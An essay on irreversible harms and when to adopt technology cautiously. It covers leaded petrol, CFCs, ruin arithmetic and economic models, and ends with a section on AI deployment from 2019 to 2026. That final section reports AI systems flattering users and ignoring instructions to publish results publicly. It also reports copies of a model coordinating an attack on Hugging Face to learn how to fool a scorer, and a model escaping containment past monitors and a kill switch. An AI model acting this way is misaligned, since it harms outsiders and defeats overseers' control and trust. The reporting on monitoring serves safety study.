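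Near misses are more useful because people survive to study them. In October 1962, by some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and another officer talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training exercise on American warning computers looked like a real Soviet attack. In September 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm. In January 1995 the Russian military briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack.

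We would expect incidents like these if the world had been very close to nuclear war for decades, so they are some evidence against the view that 77 quiet years prove deterrence safe. But it is hard to turn them into a probability of war. If each of the four had a 50 percent chance of starting a war, all of them would still pass harmlessly about 6 percent of the time, so their outcomes barely rule out a chance that high. With four incidents in 77 years, a 50 percent chance of war in each would mean a risk of about 2.6 percent a year, while a 1 percent chance would mean about 0.05 percent.

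Collecting more stories would not necessarily narrow that range. Governments have kept some incidents secret, and writers may exaggerate others. Historians also have to work out what else would have stopped each incident from becoming a war. If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, for example, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and Soviet ground radar would have found no missiles.

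## When a failure cannot be undone

Surviving a failure is different from recovering from it. Most people might survive a nuclear war, for example, and still never get back the lives they had before. Anyone who calls a failure recoverable should be able to say who recovers, what they lose in the process and how long it takes.

Customers may recover even if a company does not, as happened after the fibre bust. An unemployed plumber who left Northern Ireland after 2008 may have a good job by now, but moving and retraining could have cost him years of earnings. A loss that takes 80 years to repair is permanent for most of the people it hurts.

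### How a harm escapes recovery

A harm can become impossible to undo if it spreads faster than people can detect and stop it. Suppose a harm doubles every week, and people need four weeks to notice it and two more to respond. By then it is 64 times its original size. If it doubles every day, it will have spread as far as it can before they respond. In 1935 scientists working for Queensland's sugar industry imported about 100 cane toads, bred them and released the offspring to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. The releases had little effect on the beetles, but nobody could contain the toads, and Australia now has perhaps 200 million of them.

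A harm can also persist after people remove its cause. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. One of them lasts about 100 years on average in the atmosphere, so about 60 percent of what is there when emissions stop remains 50 years later. *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* groups CFCs with PFASs, the very durable chemicals in some non-stick pans and firefighting foams, because their persistence makes both a global threat.

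A failure can destroy the means of responding to it. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 broke the city's water mains, so firefighters had little water to fight the fires that followed, which did most of the damage.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) considers financial institutions whose AI agents all run on the same model, so that one fault can hit all of them at once. It proves that monitoring can't remove the risk of an irreversible failure and that only prevention can. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot intercept the irreversible action, and this assumption already contains most of the conclusion. It is still useful to check whether the assumption holds before anybody relies on monitoring.

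### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors, led by Thomas Midgley, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Lead's effects on the brain were already known. A Greek physician wrote in the first century that lead "makes the mind give way", and the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* uses the phrase as the title of its chapter on leaded petrol.

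In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and the manufacturer suspended sales of leaded gasoline the following spring. The US Surgeon General set up a committee, which examined about 250 people, including drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider use might create different conditions, that longer experience might reveal slow damage to health, and that the government should keep studying the risks. Sales resumed, and for about four decades the industry paid for most of the research.

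The committee's small trial before leaded petrol came into general use missed the harm. It looked for lead poisoning in adults over a few months, but the worst damage was to children's brains over many years. In 1979 the child psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. By then the United States had started to reduce the lead in petrol, partly because lead ruined catalytic converters. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

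The repair cut the average American's blood lead by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990, but it did not undo the damage lead had already done to people's brains. In a large trial, American doctors gave toddlers a drug that removes lead from the blood. The children's lead levels fell, but their test scores did not improve.

Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 per person. They combined blood measurements with earlier studies of lead and intelligence, so the total depends on the accuracy of those studies. No parent or teacher could notice so small a loss in one child, which explains part of the delay in recognizing the harm until researchers compared many children.

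The mistake of leaded petrol could be undone for the car industry and for children born later, but not for the people who grew up with it. Society kept the ability to try again, which it would have lost in a true catastrophe. Someone who argues that technology busts are harmless learning could count this as a success, but only by leaving out the people who were harmed.

### The ozone layer

Midgley's next major project was a safe refrigerant. The refrigerators of the 1920s used gases that could poison people or catch fire, and in 1928 his team found that CFCs did neither. He demonstrated this to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. CFCs passed every test that seemed relevant because they were stable. That stability also let them last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light.

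In 1973 James Lovelock and his colleagues reported that, for two common types of CFC, nearly all that had ever been made was still in the air. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, they wrote that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard". The next year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that ultraviolet light would break CFCs apart in the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. The United States banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans in 1978. But in 1982 a national scientific review estimated that if production continued at 1977 levels, the world would eventually lose only 5 to 7 percent of its ozone, and the public lost interest.

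In 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had been falling by more than 3 percent a year since the late 1970s. Nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica. Chemists then worked out that most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally bound in compounds that don't attack ozone. In the extreme cold of the polar winter, reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles release it, and it destroys ozone rapidly when the sunlight returns.

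In 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which phases out CFCs and related chemicals. Every country has since ratified it, and it has worked. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. At its worst, the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million tons between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). Weather also affects the size of the hole, so one good year proves little, but the decline in the chemicals is firmer evidence.

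The recovery of the ozone layer is probably the best example of people repairing damage to the whole planet, and it is still slow. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after the Montreal Protocol. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that emissions from chemical manufacturing and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade. WMO also says that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

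Satellites as good as today's could have detected human damage to the ozone layer by 1957, about 30 years before anybody found the ozone hole. Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) estimated this date in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* by running a climate model 16 times from 1950 onwards to separate human effects from natural variation. The detectable loss was in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, and its main cause at that point was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent that came into wide use before CFCs did. Measuring the total amount of ozone overhead would not have revealed the loss in the 1950s, because the total naturally varied by at least twice as much.

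### If chemists had chosen bromine

Paul Crutzen's Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), suggests that much of this success was luck. Crutzen, who shared the chemistry prize with Molina and Rowland, called it "a close call". He thought that if Farman's group had not kept measuring ozone in Antarctica since the late 1950s, the ozone hole might have been discovered much later, perhaps after another had opened in the north.

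Crutzen's other example, bromine, is worse. It belongs to the same chemical family as chlorine but doesn't need cold cloud particles to set it free, which makes it almost a hundred times more dangerous to ozone, atom for atom. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he argued, the world would have had a catastrophic ozone hole "everywhere and at all seasons" during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Since nobody had worried about releasing either element before 1974, he concluded that "we have been extremely lucky".

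Larger damage would also have been easier to notice, so people might have reacted sooner than they did to CFCs. But they would have had to find the cause first, and if the compounds lasted as long as CFCs do, the damage would have continued for decades after a ban.

Crutzen's example matters to anyone who cites the ozone layer as evidence that society can release a product and fix the problems later. Chlorine's milder effect on ozone was not the reason Midgley's team chose it. A much more destructive gas could have passed the same tests, including the candle. Judging a way of making decisions requires considering every product it might have let through, but we can observe only the result of the one it did.

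### A hundred attempts at 1 percent each

Ruin is a loss that ends the sequence of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of ruin, independently of the others, the chance of lasting 100 attempts is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The gain from a successful attempt doesn't appear in this formula, so no gain, however large, improves the odds of lasting.

| Chance of ruin per attempt | Chance of lasting 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
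|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |

A high average gain can hide the risk of a failure that cannot be undone. Suppose a gambler stakes all her money on every bet, with a 99 percent chance of gaining a fifth and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. On average, each bet multiplies her money by 1.188, and 100 bets multiply it by about 30 million. But she has a 63 percent chance of ending up with nothing. The average is so high only because in the other 37 percent of cases she ends up with about 83 million times what she started with.

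If a hundred gamblers each place one such bet, about one of them loses everything and the others can carry on. The start-ups in a boom are more like these gamblers, since one company's bankruptcy usually leaves the rest free to try. A technology that could ruin everybody at once puts society in the position of the single gambler, and many small investment failures are not evidence that society can safely take that risk.

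Learning can change the result if it lowers the risk fast enough. If the first attempt has a 1 percent chance of ruin and each success halves the risk of the next, the chance of never being ruined is about 98 percent. But somebody has to show that the risk is falling, and a short run without ruin is poor evidence of that. Refusing to try isn't always safe, because a society that gives up a technology keeps whatever risks the technology would have reduced.

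### What waiting is worth

Most irreversible harms fall short of ruin, and for those it can make sense to compare average gains and losses. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that the usual comparison undervalues caution. Someone who leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but the flooding can't be undone. If better information may arrive in the meantime, keeping the choice open has its own value, which economists call option value. This is true even for someone who cares only about average outcomes.

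Take a technology that is harmless with probability 0.9 and then yields a benefit *b* in each of two periods. With probability 0.1 it is harmful. In that case it yields nothing and causes a permanent loss of 100 if everybody uses it, or proportionally less if fewer people do. Adopting it everywhere at once is worth, on average,

0.9 × 2*b* − 0.1 × 100 = 1.8*b* − 10

Alternatively, 5 percent of people could try it in the first period. If the trial is certain to reveal any harm, and everybody adopts the technology in the second period if it is safe, the plan is worth

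0.9 × 1.05*b* − 0.1 × 5 = 0.945*b* − 0.5

The trial gives up 0.855*b* of expected benefit and avoids 9.5 of expected loss, so it is better when *b* is below about 11. The table compares three values of *b*.

| Benefit per period (*b*) | Adopt everywhere at once | Trial that reveals the harm | Trial that misses the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4.6 | 2.3 | −7.2 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 7.1 | −2.4 |
| 15 | 17.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |

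With a benefit of 3, adopting the technology immediately is a bad idea, but the technology is still worth trying. With a benefit of 15, waiting loses more than it saves, even though the possible harm is permanent. Irreversibility justifies giving up some benefit to get information, but only up to a limit.

The last column assumes that the harm doesn't show at small scale and that everybody adopts the technology after the trial. The plan is then worth 0.945*b* − 10, which is always less than immediate adoption, because people suffer the same harm and get the benefits later. Worse, they may feel reassured by a trial that provided no information about the harm. The Surgeon General's study of 250 people had roughly this result.

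If the trial has a probability *s* of revealing the harm, it beats immediate adoption when *b* is below about 11.1*s*. It also has to beat doing nothing, and in this example it can do both only if *s* is more than one half, whatever the benefit. Even a trial certain to reveal the harm would not have contained the cane toads, because 5 percent of the toads would soon have bred to the same numbers as a full release.

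### Learning in the laboratory or through use

Economists have built fuller versions of this calculation for AI, and they reach different conclusions because they disagree about where the information comes from.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, and it makes sense for more sectors to adopt it. The least dangerous sectors adopt first, and adoption usually speeds up later.

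In their numerical example, there is initially a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Each sector that has adopted the new technology has a 50 percent chance of being stuck with it, with yearly damage of one to five times what the sector produces. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

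In the model, people should adopt a better technology more slowly because the potential damage grows along with the technology. Future losses are discounted at 4 percent a year. If damage grows at 2.6 percent a year, the present value of a permanent loss is about 71 times the first year's loss, or 1/(0.04 − 0.026). At 3.8 percent, it is 500 times the first year's loss. Most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little. The result reverses if a disaster would do less damage than the technology does good.

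The figure of 40 to 60 years depends on the example's assumptions and isn't a forecast. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, and in the slower case it is only about 6 percent better after ten years, so waiting sacrifices little. If the technology were much better from the start, more sectors should adopt it early.

The more important assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman consider this reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before the technology is widely adopted. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

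In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of society that uses the technology, so society can learn about the harm only through use. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 5 per period if it is harmful, and can be abandoned if the harm is discovered. Someone who thinks harm is 30 percent likely expects to lose 0.5 in the first period. But full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the second period is then worth 0.7 on average, because people continue only if it is safe. The expected gain over both periods is 0.2, so the gamble is worth taking. Without the chance to learn, it would be worth taking only if harm were less than 20 percent likely.

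If adoption can't be reversed, how widely to adopt at first depends on people's initial beliefs. With the same numbers, someone who puts the chance of harm at 15 percent should start with about 71 percent of society, though they would adopt everywhere if there were nothing to learn. Someone who puts it at 21 percent should start with about 47 percent, though they would adopt nowhere if there were nothing to learn. The table gives Gans's general results for optimists, who would adopt on the present evidence, and pessimists, who would not.

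| How people learn about harm | If adoption can be reversed | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, some pessimists should speed up |
| In the laboratory, at a fixed rate | No change | Optimists should slow down, pessimists shouldn't change |

The rule that detection depends on scale makes small trials nearly useless. In the earlier example, with *b* at about 5.6, the best trial would include 75 percent of society, which is too large a share to count as a trial. Real harms differ in the scale needed to detect them. If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 20, the damage will show up among a few hundred people, whereas a change in what millions of people believe may not show up until millions use the product. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and buildings, but less well where the effects depend on how people respond,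 as with a new social media algorithm.

CFCs provide some evidence for both sides. Molina and Rowland worked out the danger from chemistry 11 years before Farman reported the ozone hole, without the world having to release more CFCs. But the calculations did not predict the hole, which people found only by measuring the atmosphere after decades of CFC use. More use would have made the damage easier to see, but so would better instruments, with much less harm to the ozone layer. Spending on detection can sometimes replace a larger experiment that would harm people's health.

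Both models also assume that a small trial does only a small amount of damage, so they don't cover cases like introduced toads, which can spread widely from a small release. Neither model deals with ruin. Acemoglu and Lensman measure a disaster in lost output, and point out that this may not be appropriate for a threat to human existence.

Their more practical proposal is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets sectors with low potential damage adopt a technology freely while the most dangerous ones wait. This can work better than leaving the choice to companies, which adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage they cause. It also fits Gans's argument fairly well, because people can learn from using the technology where mistakes do little damage. But what they learn in low-risk sectors may not apply to high-risk ones.

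### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known argument against too much caution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to requiring proof that a new thing is harmless before anyone tries it. Nobody can supply that proof, he argued, because people learn what is dangerous largely by using things and correcting their mistakes. A society that forbids small errors therefore learns less and may be less prepared for large ones.

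He also argued that new technologies replace older dangers, so blocking them also harms people. Because many dangers are unexpected, in his view, a society may do better to build up general resources, such as wealth and knowledge, than to guard against particular threats. He accepted that prevention makes sense when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it.

Much of Wildavsky's argument is right. Surgery, aviation and refrigeration all became safer through use, and a rich country can afford flood defences and hospitals that help against dangers nobody foresaw. But trial and error works only if people can detect errors while they are still small. Lead harmed people for decades before anybody measured the damage, and in Crutzen's bromine example the first clear error would have been global. The argument is strongest for failures that people can recover from and learn from, so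 they still have to find out whether a particular failure would be of that kind.

### The victims of delay

When a new product kills someone, the victim is known and the family may sue. Deaths caused by delaying a product are harder to recognize, because the death certificate lists a heart attack or pneumonia and nobody connects it with a product that was not yet on sale. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, each month of unnecessary delay results in more than 800 deaths, but nobody can name the people who would have lived.

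Caution can also prevent inventions. Gans cites a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of liability for faulty products. Patients don't notice the absence of an implant that was never invented. Some of those inventions might have been dangerous or useless, so the benefit to patients did not necessarily fall by 35 percent.

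Nuclear power is the largest example. Most people have heard of Chernobyl and Fukushima, but far fewer could name a town where coal smoke has killed people. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. After Fukushima, Germany began closing its reactors early. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost power, and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

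These estimates depend on assumptions about how many deaths a given amount of smoke causes and what would have replaced the reactors, but they could be off by a good deal without changing the conclusion that caution about reactors has killed people. The danger of a reactor also does not look much like ruin. Chernobyl made a large area unsafe to live in for generations, an unrecoverable loss for the people who lived there, but other countries could still learn from it and build better reactors.

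Nuclear power also shows that early choices can be hard to reverse even when there is no accident. Gans cites Kevin Bryan's research on how military needs, rather than safety or efficiency, shaped the early choice of reactor designs. By the time people discover a technology's faults, they may have invested so much in one design that the alternatives are no longer practical. Gans therefore recommends public funding for several approaches, even if one dominates the market.

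### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The precautionary principle holds roughly that governments may act against a serious danger before scientists are certain it exists. It is now part of many laws and constitutions, according to Gee's *More or less precaution?*. Critics say it leads governments to regulate dangers that turn out to be imaginary.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics or others had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence indicated, with at least "high confidence", that the risk was absent. Only four cases met this standard: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight.

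About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. Wildavsky, for example, had written that acid rain did little or no harm to American forests, but a federal research programme found that it had damaged sensitive high-altitude spruce and fir forests. For another third, scientists had not settled whether the risk was real. The rest included alarms that regulators had never acted on and cases where reducing one risk had increased another.

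This is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, which their sample can't establish. They started with cases that people had complained about, most of them from a few publications, rather than a complete list of precautionary rules. Four out of 88 is therefore not the rate at which such rules are mistaken.

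The definition also leaves out some harmful mistakes, such as a rule that is far too strict about a real but tiny risk. It also excludes the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because regulators took no action on it. But many parents acted on the claim, and in England vaccination fell to about 80 percent and measles came back.

If half the cases in the unsettled third prove harmless and regulators had acted on them, the number of false alarms would rise from four to nearly 20. Mobile phones were one of the unsettled cases, and a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that they probably don't cause brain cancer.

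Because of the hot stove effect, regulators may never learn that some of their bans were mistakes. If a government bans a harmless product early enough, nobody will ever have the decades of data needed to be highly confident that it was harmless.

Successful caution is also easy to overlook. When a ban prevents a disaster, there are no victims to count, so the ban looks unnecessary. The sedative thalidomide is an exception because different countries made different choices. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better evidence of its safety, and she kept refusing for more than a year despite pressure from the manufacturer. In countries that had approved it, thalidomide caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies. If those countries had waited too, Americans would have had very little evidence that the delay had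 helped.

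## Learning from deployed AI systems, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI first released a model in steps in 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user gave it, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August. Meanwhile, university researchers tested whether readers believed GPT-2's writing and whether extremists could adapt it. In November OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had published a copy they had built themselves.

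Anyone could download GPT-2 and run it on their own machine, so OpenAI couldn't see how they used it. From June 2020 the company kept its newer models on its own computers and let developers use them over the internet. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, which covers about two years of this, reports that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. If OpenAI had kept the models in the laboratory and prepared only for the dangers it expected, some of that preparation would have been for the wrong dangers.

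### The case for releasing in steps

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) appeared three weeks after the company released GPT-4, which it had spent more than six months making safer. The statement argues that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. OpenAI therefore releases its systems to a steadily growing group of users and makes improvements as it learns from them. As an example, the statement cites answers that ChatGPT's users had flagged as wrong, which were a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate.

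Arithmetic supports the argument. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. If OpenAI then admits enough users for a million conversations a day, the failure should happen about ten times on the first day, compared with about a thousand times at 100 million conversations a day. The smaller release does a hundredth of the daily harm and can still reveal a rare failure that an affordable laboratory test would probably miss, provided somebody recognises one of those ten conversations as a failure.

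In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, safety lessons would come from treating weak systems with "outsized caution", as the company had treated GPT-2. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

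OpenAI claims that releasing in steps provides evidence from real use, gives society time to adapt and lets mistakes be corrected early, but it doesn't claim that this will always be enough. In its 2025 statement, it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones and accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release. OpenAI might then give access only to trusted users, or release tools the AI developed instead of the AI itself. Even if lessons transfer to stronger systems, the method has to work on today's systems first.

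Extra time to prepare is the hardest benefit to check. OpenAI says that early releases have brought more people into the discussion about adopting AI, which is surely true of ChatGPT. But the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, points out that ChatGPT also set off a huge increase in spending on AI. If an early release gives people two more years to get used to AI but also makes powerful AI arrive two years sooner, they have gained no time to prepare.

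thezvi nevertheless supports iterative deployment for current systems, on the condition that developers use it "in part to figure out when to stop". He also defends the caution over GPT-2. Nobody knew in early 2019 what people would do with it, so the fact that nothing terrible happened doesn't make the caution a mistake.

### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it became excessively flattering. It praised terrible business ideas, and in one widely shared exchange it congratulated a user for giving up their medication. Users complained and posted examples, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. The company later added tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

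This counts in favour of the method. The failure was easy to notice, and OpenAI could reverse it within days, faster than most industries correct a product with hundreds of millions of customers. The next release also had to pass a new test.

But OpenAI could have learned some of this without the release. In its published account, the company said several expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it released the model after its other tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version.

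Real use also contributed to the problem, because OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give flattery a thumbs up. User feedback was therefore misleading until enough users noticed how strange the conversations had become. A model that flattered people more subtly might have kept its good ratings for months.

### A result published without permission

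The best evidence for iterative deployment comes from an internal release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work by itself for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI let some of its staff use it under monitoring, the model did things that the company's tests had not covered. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get past it.

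OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. Because steps that look harmless individually may add up to something the user would not have approved, it added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. Then it restored limited access. OpenAI found that models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in actual use.

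OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than before, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind, so new failures would have been a harder test. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access, but that is too short a period to provide much evidence about rare failures.

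One of the original failures couldn't be undone. In an internal test, OpenAI gave the model the task from a public contest, which is to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significant improvement. Staff had told it to report its results only on an internal channel, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask for public submissions.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but several contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries, which cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890, cite it. One of them came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Another company was testing Claude on the contest. Claude read the withdrawn entry, built on it and credited OpenAI's model.

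The disclosure did no obvious damage and may even have helped the contest. OpenAI could pause the model, improve it and try again, but the contestants had already read what it disclosed. Closing the entry would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a customer's medical records or a recipe for a pathogen.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

While OpenAI was preparing that account, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July and said it happened during an internal test of the models' hacking ability. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had left off the safeguards described on 20 July.

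OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym. Copies of the models, each supposed to work alone on its own task, gained access to the internet and began leaving one another messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones. OpenAI later asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. The groups found that about 1,200 copies had exchanged 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

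In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and admits that staff had seen several signs of trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports an alert on 27 June.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw a model using the message board, and models reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July trouble did not know how significant this was |
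| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The models' activity crashed a shared service | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert | Staff traced the break-in to their own models |

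About eight weeks passed between the first sign and the discovery, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI already had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Lessons from released products had produced effective safeguards, but OpenAI hadn't applied them to these tests.

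The incident also shows how easily investigators can misread a cause. OpenAI first said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the models had already worked out how to produce the answers, but expected the automatic scorer to reject answers they had got by cheating. They said the models attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In its August report, OpenAI agreed that most of the models already had the answers, and added that its version of the scorer didn't make the check they were worried about, so the attack had no effect on their scores.

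If OpenAI had stopped at its first explanation, it might have concentrated on hiding the answers better, which would not have kept models that already had the answers from using them. The later explanation suggests other remedies, such as rewarding a model for saying that a task looks impossible. OpenAI says it is now training its models to say so.

Advocates of iterative deployment assume that release is the risky step, so a company should test a model somewhere safer and then release it gradually. In this case, the testing harmed outsiders. A model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, so a slower or smaller public release would have made no difference. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

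### Two pauses and a delayed model

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI cited the break-in and preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the company had never before paused development over safety.

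According to the statement, the monitors missed the break-in because OpenAI had concentrated them on the work it considered most dangerous, such as training its leading models and letting staff use them to write code. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, uses tools in training or testing. The monitors use roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models they monitor. OpenAI would hardly have committed that much computing power without evidence that the danger was real.

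It's harder to say whether the pause was long enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether laboratories take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than any fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs a safety nonprofit, told Axios that how long and how strong such efforts are would depend partly on market pressure. OpenAI decided on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking ability. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that five weeks later the model was already on the market and so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. By then, Altman was discussing a joint pause with rival companies.

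The August measures didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September a model in a training run reached the public internet and used somebody else's chatbot. OpenAI had written a safety case for the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

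OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra during that pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. This time it listened to its researchers instead of leaving the public to find the problem, which is some evidence that it had learned from its failures.

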